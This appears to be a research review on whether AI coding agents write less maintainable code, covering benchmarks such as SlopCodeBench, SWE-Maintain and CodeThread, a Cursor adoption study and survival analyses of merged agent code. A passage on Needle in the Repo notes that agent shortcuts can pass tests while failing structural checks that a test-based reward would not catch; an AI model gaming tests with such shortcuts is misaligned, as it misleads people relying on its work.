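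Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth was unavoidable because the programs were gaining features.

In at least one case, much of the added complexity was avoidable. For a problem called forge, Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing resources. The first version of its main function, which runs when the program starts, had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. It used argparse, a module that comes with Python, to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The model had replaced argparse with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options has two matching branches, one for values after a space and one for values after an equals sign. A later specification may have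 given the model a reason to drop argparse, but one helper function could still have handled all seven options.

Repetition of this sort was common. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured the latest versions of 473 Python projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while the agents' programs averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Only 18 of the projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, had about the same erosion (0.33) as projects with over 10,000 (0.37), so careful upkeep of famous projects doesn't explain the gap.

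The evidence that agents' code also gets worse faster is weaker. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, compared with 77% for agents, but verbosity rose in 68%, close to the agents' 75.5%. Per step, agents' erosion grew five times as fast and their verbosity nearly seven times as fast. However, an agent's step is a whole batch of new features, while a human project's step is the stretch between two random commits. The human projects also did different jobs from the benchmark's programs, and many had years of history, so the comparison cannot separate what the tasks required from what the agents chose.

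A project can have a high verbosity score for a good reason. Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library of AI models, is one of the most verbose human projects. It scores 0.45 because it implements each family of models separately, repeating code across files. This makes the library longer, but someone can change one family without worrying about breaking the others.

### The same tasks with less complexity

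Giving the same model the same problems with a different prompt provides better evidence about choice. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives to the basic prompt. In the anti-slop prompt, they asked for clean code without giant functions and listed habits to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. The plan-first prompt includes a similar list and adds instructions to plan, write a simple solution and tidy it up at the end.

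| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
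| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, to below the human average. But it fully passed only 18 checkpoints instead of 29, so some of the complexity it left out may have handled cases that the tests check. GPT 5.4 is a clearer example, because its erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28 while the share of checkpoints where it passed all the newly added tests rose slightly, from 23.5% to 25.5%. The problems therefore didn't require nearly as much concentrated complexity as the model produced by default.

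With the two prompts that produced cleaner code, cost per checkpoint rose by about 12% on average. The share of checkpoints fully passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. Each row in the table comes from a single run, and 2.4 points is about five checkpoints, so chance could account for some of the loss. GPT 5.5's loss of 11 or more checkpoints under each prompt is less likely to be due to chance.

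The prompts improved the initial code quality much more than they slowed its decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with. An agent can easily keep functions small when it starts in an empty folder, but by the sixth checkpoint, doing so may require splitting up a large function that already works. The anti-slop prompt for later checkpoints also includes an instruction to focus only on the new features.

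The scores may have improved more than the code did, because the prompts name some of the habits that the measures penalize. It's also unclear how much a lower erosion score helps the next author. Across the benchmark's runs, erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

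Newer models write less redundant code, but they still concentrate complexity. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra ranks first there, with a run that fully passed 16.3% of checkpoints. Its verbosity in that run was 0.16, slightly below the human average, but its erosion was 0.56. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an erosion of 0.47, and one run of GPT 6 Sol had 0.79, higher than any of the 15 models in the original comparison.

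The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, also affects erosion. Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high effort. The extra-high run cost $4.17 per checkpoint, compared with $0.99 for the medium run, and fully passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

### Reusing what the project already has

A program can score well on erosion and verbosity even if it doesn't use an existing function that does the job. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this aspect of quality, which depends on abstractions. An abstraction is code that other parts of a program can use without relying on its internal details. Good abstractions let a developer make a change in one place.

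Zhu and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that has two plausible solutions. One follows the project's structure, and the other is a shortcut that produces the same behaviour. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a second hidden program, the structural oracle, checks for signs of the shortcut. A submission must pass both.

The simplest project has a function that adds two whole numbers, and over three steps the agent must make it work for three more number types. Of the 23 configurations tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The intended answer is a template, a single definition that the compiler adapts to each type. Some programmers wouldn't call the copies a fault, because four one-line functions are easy to read and a template also accepts types that nobody had in mind, such as text. The copies take more work than a template only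 if more types are added later, though by the last step the agent had good reason to expect that.

Another project already has code that reads and checks search filters. The agent has to add support for filters typed on a single line, such as "status=open". The intended solution converts the line to the existing format and passes it to the existing checker. None of the 23 configurations passed. The oracle for this project searches the new code for a few telltale strings, including the name of a standard function that turns text into numbers. Zhu and colleagues tested each oracle on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using it, but a string search can still reject a sound design they didn't foresee.

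They sorted the projects into nine dimensions of maintainability:

| Dimension | What a good change does | Projects | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Gives changing data one clear owner | 2 | 58.7% |
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and file access out of the core logic | 2 | 47.8% |
| Testability | Lets tests control time and randomness | 3 | 44.9% |
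| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without special cases | 2 | 41.3% |
| Reuse | Uses existing code instead of a parallel version | 3 | 31.9% |
| Interface discipline | Keeps connections narrow and parts interchangeable | 2 | 26.1% |
| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate parts | 2 | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | Makes each part rely only on what it needs | 2 | 4.3% |

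The exact order of the dimensions means little, because each has only two or three projects and each configuration attempted each project once. All the passes for reuse, for example, came from a single project. More data supports the gap between projects with one change and projects with several steps. Configurations passed 53.5% of the single-change projects and 20.6% of the multi-step ones, where an early design choice stays in the code and later requests build on it.

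The pass rates also don't separate badly structured code from code that doesn't work. In the results by project for dependency control, 2 of 46 attempts passed, 4 passed the tests but failed the oracle, and the other 40 failed the tests or did not compile. The agents in this experiment could read the project but not run anything, so they couldn't compile their code to find errors, as coding agents normally can. The 4.3% pass rate therefore reflects an inability to carry out the change more than a preference for shortcuts.

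A reward based on tests would not penalize submissions that pass the tests but fail the oracle. Zhu and colleagues count 64 of these in 483 attempts, but their results by project add up to only 32. Another 175 attempts passed both checks, so between 15% and 27% of the submissions that passed the tests had the structural fault, depending on which count is right.

The strongest configurations, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, passed 12 of the 21 projects. Both models are now several releases old. Snorkel AI also lists results for more recent models on LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 48.9%.

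### What happened in 806 projects that adopted Cursor

The agents in both benchmarks worked alone, but in most real projects people choose what to ask for and can reject or rewrite the result. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar recent history.

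Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time instead of levels. Suppose complexity rises by 50% in a project after it adopts the tool, and by 20% in similar projects over the same months. The method attributes only the excess to the tool, which is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a rise of 25%. He and colleagues fitted a model to all the months without Cursor:

log complexity = project effect + month effect + adjustments for measured traits

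The traits include the project's age, its lines of code and its number of contributors. The model then predicts how complex each adopter's code would have been without Cursor. On average, total cognitive complexity was 41.6% higher than predicted (a difference of 0.348 in its natural logarithm). Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%. Lines added per month rose by 28.6% on average, but that gain was concentrated in the first two months, while the extra complexity and warnings remained.

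The 41.6% estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. An older version of difference-in-differences gives 26.0%. A third version, which estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, gives a fall of 3.8%, with a margin of error that includes zero. He et al. prefer the first method because it pools more data and avoids a known bias in the older one. They note that the third estimate is noisy because many monthly groups have fewer than 100 projects. They advise caution about all the results on code quality.

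The projects chose when to adopt Cursor, and no method can fully correct for that. A team may install it just as it begins a burst of new features, which would have raised complexity with any editor. Adopters and comparison projects had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but cannot rule out a change of plans in the same month. The effect was stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if the tool were the cause. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the result compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time. The models involved are now well out of date.

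Most of the rise in complexity also seems to come from having more code. He and colleagues fitted a second model of how size, speed and complexity affect one another from month to month. In that model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests adopters got more warnings because they had more code, not because each line was worse. The effect on complexity shrank to about 9%, though this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the second model also holds the previous month's complexity fixed.

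The 9% is the study's closest estimate of the complexity agents added beyond what the work needed, because it compares projects that were growing in similar ways. It doesn't show that the same features could have been built more simply, since nobody built a second version to compare. It is also an average over each project's entire code, including code written before the project adopted Cursor, so the new code alone could be more than 9% more complex.

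## Does agent-written code make the next change harder?

A high complexity score matters only if the complexity slows down or spoils later work. SlopCodeBench found a near-zero correlation between erosion and later success, but its checkpoints also differed in their requirements, so the result doesn't settle whether complexity makes later work harder. A cleaner test is to give one agent the same later task twice, with the same instructions and tests, starting once from code that people wrote and once from code that an agent wrote. A consistent difference in success must then come from the inherited code.

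For each task, let *H* be 1 if the agent succeeds on the human-written code and 0 if it fails, and let *A* be the same for the agent-written code. The effect of the inherited code is the average of *A* − *H*. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 on both versions, fails 45 on both, and solves 10 only on the human code and 5 only on the agent code. The effect is (5 − 10)/100, a loss of 5 percentage points.

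Language models vary from run to run, so some tasks would have different outcomes even if both runs started from identical code. In the example, the evidence therefore comes from the uneven split between the 10 and the 5, and the total of 15 tasks with different outcomes is weak evidence by itself.

### Rewriting functions that already existed

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such pairs with a framework called CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks, each a fix, feature or refactoring in a real project, from four existing benchmarks. For each task, they emptied the functions involved, leaving only the names and parameters, and an agent filled them in from a written description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and still failed the tests for the later task. Finally, the agent attempted the later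 task on its own version and on the developers' version.

All four models produced usable versions for 406 of the tasks. Adding up the published results for those tasks gives these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 |
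| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 |

The average loss was 5.5 points. The largest loss on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks require long changes across several files of professional code. Some of the other large differences are based on very few tasks. GPT-5 lost 12.5 points on a benchmark of new features, but only 16 of the benchmark's tasks were usable for all four models, so the loss amounts to two tasks. Refactoring tasks had the largest average loss, at 8.2 points, compared with about 4 for bug fixes.

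*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, appears to report the same experiment under another title. The design and the four models match, so it adds no independent evidence. The reported losses range from 1.0 to 13.0 points. The abstract emphasizes complexity and verbosity more, and both grew more when agents built on agent code.

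However, greater complexity did not explain which tasks failed. Across all the usable tasks, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases in which the agent succeeded on only one version of the code. It was the human code in 64.3% of them and the agent code in 35.7%. For the 405 cases with complete data, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case shifts the odds that the agent succeeded on the human code. An odds ratio of 1 means no shift.

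The regression included four standard measures of the code the agent had first written: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, the number of executable statements, and Halstead volume, a size score based on counts of operators and operands. Each compares the agent's version with the developers'. The odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, but the intervals are wide (0.53 to 1.61 for cyclomatic complexity), so the regression cannot exclude a moderate effect. The agents also had little room to write tangled code, because the descriptions fixed each function's parameters and often listed the implementation steps.

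A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled bad input differently from the developers' version, for example by adding a check like the first None check in the long version of get_port. When it did, the odds that only the developers' version worked were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a probability of 50% to 65%.

The developers' code was also more likely to be the version that worked when the agent's second change was longer on its own code than on theirs, and when the task was easier for other models. The extra length may be a symptom of difficulty, since agents often write more when they struggle with a task.

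Patel and colleagues then had a language model check whether the changed treatment of bad input, or any other difference in behaviour, had caused the later failure. It examined 262 cases where agents solved the later task on human code but failed it on agent code, and where the agent's first version behaved differently from the developers'. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and judged the failure unrelated in 74.4%. Many of the unrelated failures were probably due to chance, because agents also failed 162 tasks on human code that they solved on agent code.

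### Three changes in a row

In CodeThread, agent code had to pass the existing tests before anything was built on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, dropped that condition. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines outside the test files.

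An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once starting from its own. Each task begins in a fresh session, so only the files carry over. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 1,996 pairs of runs in total.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often on their own earlier work (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), close to the average loss in CodeThread. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. Both runs start from identical code on the first task of each episode, which provides a check that CodeThread lacks. On those first tasks, the runs differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

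The loss reached 14.0 points when a run also had to pass the tests of all earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues split the runs by whether the agent's inherited code already failed some of those tests:

| Later tasks | Pairs | All tests pass, human history | All tests pass, agent history | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
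| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the agents' starting repositories already failed earlier tests. In most of these, the agent had not finished an earlier task. On average, the ten combinations solved about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks began with unfinished work. In 28% of the failing repositories, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, and in 38% the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% had missing names or mismatched parameters, which can happen when an agent chooses different names from the developers.

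Agents almost never repaired these failures. They couldn't see the tests, and nobody had asked them to do anything but the new task. Much of the 14-point loss therefore comes from counting one early failure again at each later step. But repeated counting doesn't explain the 7.6-point loss on the new task alone, and a 4.4-point loss remains when the inherited failures are only wrong results.

Where the inherited code passed the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task, the difference favoured the agent's own code by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1. A disadvantage of more than half a point is therefore unlikely on this measure. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a larger disadvantage remains possible. The comparison also covers only episodes in which the agent had succeeded so far. These were easier, as the 54.3% success rate on human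 history shows, so we can infer little from them about the code agents write when they can barely manage a task.

### A missing line ending

One episode shows how an early mistake can spoil a later task. It comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, and the agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first task was to add a function, from_string, that creates a set of patches from a piece of text. The existing code expected an open file and read it line by line. The developers made the text behave like a file:

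```python
return cls(StringIO(data))
```

The agent split the text into a list of lines:

```python
return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

Python's splitlines() removes the invisible character at the end of each line, while reading from a file keeps it, so the agent's version failed the hidden tests even though the two look equivalent. Passing True to splitlines() would have kept the line endings.

The second task was to let the library's main constructor accept text directly. When the agent started from the developers' code, it found StringIO, used it in the constructor and passed the tests. When it started from its own code, it found splitlines() and used that instead, which put the same mistake in a second place and made the new tests fail too.

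Both versions are one simple line, and their cyclomatic and cognitive complexity would be the same, so a penalty on complexity or diff size would have given the agent no reason to prefer the correct one.

### Regressions over longer histories

Most projects involve many more than three tasks, and *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents over longer stretches. Each of its 100 tasks takes two versions of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and asks the agents to change the earlier version so that it passes the later version's tests. One agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A second agent implements them but is not allowed to run the tests. This cycle repeats up to 20 times, and each round starts from the code left by the previous one.

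Chen and colleagues counted a regression whenever a change broke a test that had passed before. Most of the 20 models they tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two models, both Claude Opus, got through more than half. This is a strict standard over so many rounds. A model with an independent 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time.

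Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. The agents' earlier code could have made later changes harder, but the agents also tended to meet the easier requirements first, leaving the harder ones for later. The benchmark cannot separate these two explanations without a second run that starts from the developers' code at the same point. The ban on running tests probably also raised the number of regressions, since agents can normally run them.

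The benchmark also shows that a small diff doesn't guarantee simple code. On tasks they solved, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the developers had, yet all 20 scored worse than the developers more often than better on the maintainability index, which combines cyclomatic complexity with other measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' additional lines went into better structure. Some must have, but the developers' version also contains everything else they did in those months, including work that no test required.

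### Tangled code, changed behaviour or broken tests?

The right change to training depends on what makes later work harder. If agents break tests, a reward based on tests already addresses the problem, provided the tests cover the earlier behaviour and the agent's training includes enough of them. If agents change behaviour that no test checks, the remedy is more tests or a comparison with the old code's behaviour. A complexity penalty would help mainly if the code is tangled.

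SWE-Maintain suggests that broken tests explain the loss. In CodeThread, agents lost 5.5 points on average even though their first versions had passed every existing test, so broken tests can't be the whole explanation. In SWE-Maintain, however, the loss disappeared under the most similar condition.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites functions that the later task concerns. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones, so bad code from an earlier task may not make them harder. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, while CodeThread's largest loss occurred in professional codebases. The models also differ, and GPT-5 had no overall loss even in CodeThread. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

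The 54 failures traced in CodeThread give some direct evidence of changed behaviour. A failure in SWE-Maintain looks similar, but it arose because later code relied on the developers' solution. The task was to make parse_crontab, a project that reads schedules for automatic jobs, work with Python 3. The developers defined two missing names once for the whole module, while the agent replaced the outdated calls only in the function it was working on. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the code included additions from the project's real history that used the developers' two names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

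The experiment itself partly caused that failure. The developers wrote the later additions for a module where those names existed. Anyone adding the same code to the agent's version would have got an error immediately and could have defined the names then.

The evidence that tangled code makes the next task harder is the weakest, at least when an agent does that task. Pan and colleagues found that neither extra changed lines nor higher cognitive complexity in an agent's earlier change predicted failure on the next task. Lower complexity was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only on its own code, but there were just 53 such cases. The clearest pattern was that an earlier change helped when it had touched the functions that the next task would modify, but an agent could not have known in advance which functions those would be.

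These results don't show that tangled code is harmless, because most of them cover only whether the agent eventually passed the tests. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code and found no difference in whether agents finished their tasks, but the agents left a smaller footprint in the cleaner version. A language model can read a 240-line function in seconds, but for a person, reading and understanding the code is a large part of the work.

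### When people make the next change

People still make most of the changes to agent-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that human developers made 88.6% of the later modifications to code that agents wrote under human supervision, and 85.7% of those to code from Devin, an autonomous agent. Such records don't show how long the same change would have taken on code written by a person.

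*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on this question. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application for finding recipes. The first phase produced 76 solutions, 39 from people who used AI assistants and 37 from people who did not. In the second phase, 75 new participants, who were not allowed to use AI, each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend the recipe search to take account of cost.

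Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The finished programs averaged 8.49 on CodeHealth with AI-assisted code and 8.44 without. CodeHealth is a scale from 1 to 10 on which code scores lower the more common design problems it has and the more severe they are. Test coverage was about 70% in both groups.

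Borg and colleagues found no systematic advantage or disadvantage from AI assistance, though the groups differed in some details. In the AI-assisted group, 22 of 40 participants made an already complicated method worse, compared with 11 of 35 in the other group. Many of them added a third condition to a search function that already checked for two. But participants in the AI-assisted group also removed complicated methods more often and were less likely to write functions that take long lists of simple values.

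The experiment was too small to detect a modest slowdown. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, but they got 75. Their Bayesian estimate for changing code from habitual AI users ranges from 46% faster to 33% slower. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

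The results also reflect the assistants in use between October 2024 and January 2025, most commonly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Borg and colleagues, who collected the data in that period, saw no participant give the entire task to an autonomous agent, so the first developers could shape and correct the code as they went. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so, as in CodeThread, nobody inherited code that failed its tests.

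A more recent experiment tested an agent, but had people extend their own code rather than someone else's. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their code and extended it without the agent. Those who had used the agent completed more of the first task but understood their code much less well, and they did only slightly better on the extension. Within this group, students understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code. This is some evidence that simplicity helps people, although how the students worked also affected their understanding.

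### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared how experienced developers change code written by a current agent with how they make the same change to human-written code, when they have no help from the agent and weren't there when it wrote the code. Patel and colleagues describe this test as a natural complement to CodeThread, but they left it out because they would have had to recruit many developers.

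Both versions should have to pass the same tests, so that the result does not depend on one being unfinished. The developers should not know who wrote the code they receive. The experiment should measure how long they take and what they break. The changes should be large enough that understanding the existing code is a substantial part of the work. Several participants in the study by Borg and colleagues found the second task too simple, and one reported spending less than five minutes on the code changes.

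It would also need many more people or a more efficient design. By the standard calculation, reliably detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 800 participants if each works on only one version. Fewer would be needed if each developer worked on both kinds of code, with different tasks in a random order. Developers differ greatly in speed, and this design would compare each developer with themselves.

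A comparison of agent code with human code would still not show whether complexity itself slows developers down, which is what matters most for a complexity penalty. If developers were slower on the agent's code, the cause could instead be unfamiliar naming, missing explanations or changed behaviour. It would help to test a third version, the agent's code rewritten to be simpler but with the same behaviour and names. If developers were no faster on that version, a penalty that pushed agents towards lower complexity scores would do little for the people who maintain their code.

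## How much agent code is rewritten or repaired after merging?

Version control records which commit added each line of code and which later commit changed or removed it. Unlike benchmarks with staged tasks, these records show what happens in working projects, where people decide which code to change and when. Researchers have used them to follow merged agent code for months and compare it with human code.

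### GitClear's churn figures

GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, popularized the idea that AI-written code soon gets thrown away. Its report *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) defined code churn as the share of code reverted or substantially revised within two weeks of reaching the repository. Across 153 million changed lines from GitClear's customers and popular open-source projects, churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. The report became known for the claim that churn would double from its 2021 level. That claim depends on a projection of 7.1% for 2024, which GitClear made by having GPT-4 extend a curve through the earlier years.

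These figures show only that churn and AI use rose over the same years. The data didn't record which lines an AI had written. The report gives a correlation of 0.98 between churn and GitHub Copilot use, but the Copilot figures were assumptions (0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Almost anything else that grew over those three years would correlate about as well.

GitClear later got usage data directly from the makers of AI tools. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) reports that regular AI users churned 87 lines a week and non-users 9. The regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much, so their churn was a little over twice as high relative to output. Harding attributes most of the output gap to who the heavy users are, such as senior engineers and people at startups. Regular users' own output had risen only about 25% in a year. The churn gap also compares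 different people, so the same factors may explain part of it. GitClear's next report covered 623 million changes up to 2026, and Harding describes churn as up "only somewhat" in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

### Following a line until it changes

A two-week limit misses most of a line's life. Survival analysis measures how long each line lasts after the merge before someone changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the data ends. Statisticians call these lines censored because we know only that they lasted at least that long.

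A survival curve gives the estimated share of lines still unchanged *t* days after merging:

S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

The product has one factor for each day up to *t* on which lines changed. In each factor, *d* is the number of lines that changed that day, and *n* is the number that were unchanged and still under observation just before. Suppose we follow 100 lines and 10 of them change on day 10. On day 30, the data ends for 40 of the remaining 90 because they entered the project later, which leaves 50. On day 60, 5 of those change. The estimated share of lines still unchanged is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.81. Counting 15 changes among 100 lines would give 0.85, which is too high because it treats the 40 lines as unchanged through day 60, when their data ended on day 30.

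Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. If 2 in every 1,000 surviving human lines change on a given day, and 3 in every 1,000 surviving agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means agent lines change sooner than human lines. The published figure is normally an average over the whole study period.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged, but agent code tends to be newer, so it had had less time to be changed. After adjustment for the lines' ages, their repositories and the kind of file, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear difference in how quickly agent and human lines were replaced.

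### How the measurement changes the answer

Suppose a project merges three pull requests from an agent and three from people, and we follow each of them for 90 days.

| Author | Lines added | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 180 | Someone moves the file to another folder on day 40 |
| Agent | 10 | Someone rewrites them all on day 5 |
| Agent | 10 | Nothing |
| Human | 80 | Someone rewrites 16 of them on day 60 |
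| Human | 10 | Nothing |
| Human | 10 | Nothing |

The share of changed code depends on three choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way, or make by accident:

| Method | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, moved lines followed, every line counts equally | 5% | 16% |
| The same, but only 14 days | 5% | 0% |
| The same as the first, but a moved line counts as changed | 95% | 16% |
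| The same as the first, but every pull request counts equally | 33% | 7% |

The agent's code looks more durable by the first method and less durable by the other three.

Much the same happens with real data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, published in November 2026, compared several ways of tracking the same lines and checked about 300 of them by hand. A tracker that looked for each line at its original line number was right about only 35.9% of the changes it reported, compared with 98.7% for one that followed lines through moves and renames.

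Large pull requests had a similar effect. One pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines from the autonomous agent Devin, and hardly any of those lines changed. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 with that pull request and 1.42 without it, though neither figure differed reliably from 1. Third-party and generated files also distorted the comparison, because projects replace them in bulk and nearly all of their lines came from human pull requests. When these files were included, human code looked almost three times as likely to change as agent code. Excluding them brought the hazard ratios to about 0.9.

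### Is agent code disposable?

The re-analysis revisits the same group's earlier paper, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). That paper tested the "disposable code hypothesis", that projects merge agent code quickly and soon modify or delete it. The researchers followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. With every pull request counting equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines lasted somewhat longer than human lines in the same repositories. The difference came from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex. Devin's code was close to human code, at 0.95. When every line counted equally, neither group differed significantly from human code.

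*Revisiting* then combined the measurement choices into 88 analyses of the same code. In 24 of the 44 analyses of supervised agents, the agents' code lasted longer than human code, and in one it changed sooner. This tendency toward longer-lasting code is stronger than chance would produce, although Copilot accounts for much of it.

Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code depended on how the analysis handled uncertainty. One commit often changes hundreds of lines in a repository at once, so those lines aren't independent pieces of evidence. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories when the analysis ignored this, but in only 3 when it accounted for it, about as many as with randomly shuffled labels. Comparisons within repositories detected no difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code, so these comparisons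 could have missed a difference smaller than roughly threefold.

There is therefore no good evidence that agent code in general gets replaced sooner. Code from the supervised agents may even last slightly longer than code written by people, though developers choose the agents' tasks and could be choosing self-contained ones.

### Bug fixes

Total replacement counts repairs together with new features, reformatting and clean-up. When Xia and Miller separated these, they did find a difference in bug fixes. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines (hazard ratio 1.51, 95% interval 1.06 to 2.16). People made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to agent lines, and agents made the rest.

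A difference of 1.3 lines in 100 is modest, and a bug-fixing commit may change lines that did not contain the bug. The result also depends on which commits are classified as bug fixes. Xia and Miller classified commits using rules based on file types and commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. Their classifications agreed very well with one author's labels on 100 commits. But when *Revisiting* applied their design to its own data, the finding on repairs depended on the choice of classifier.

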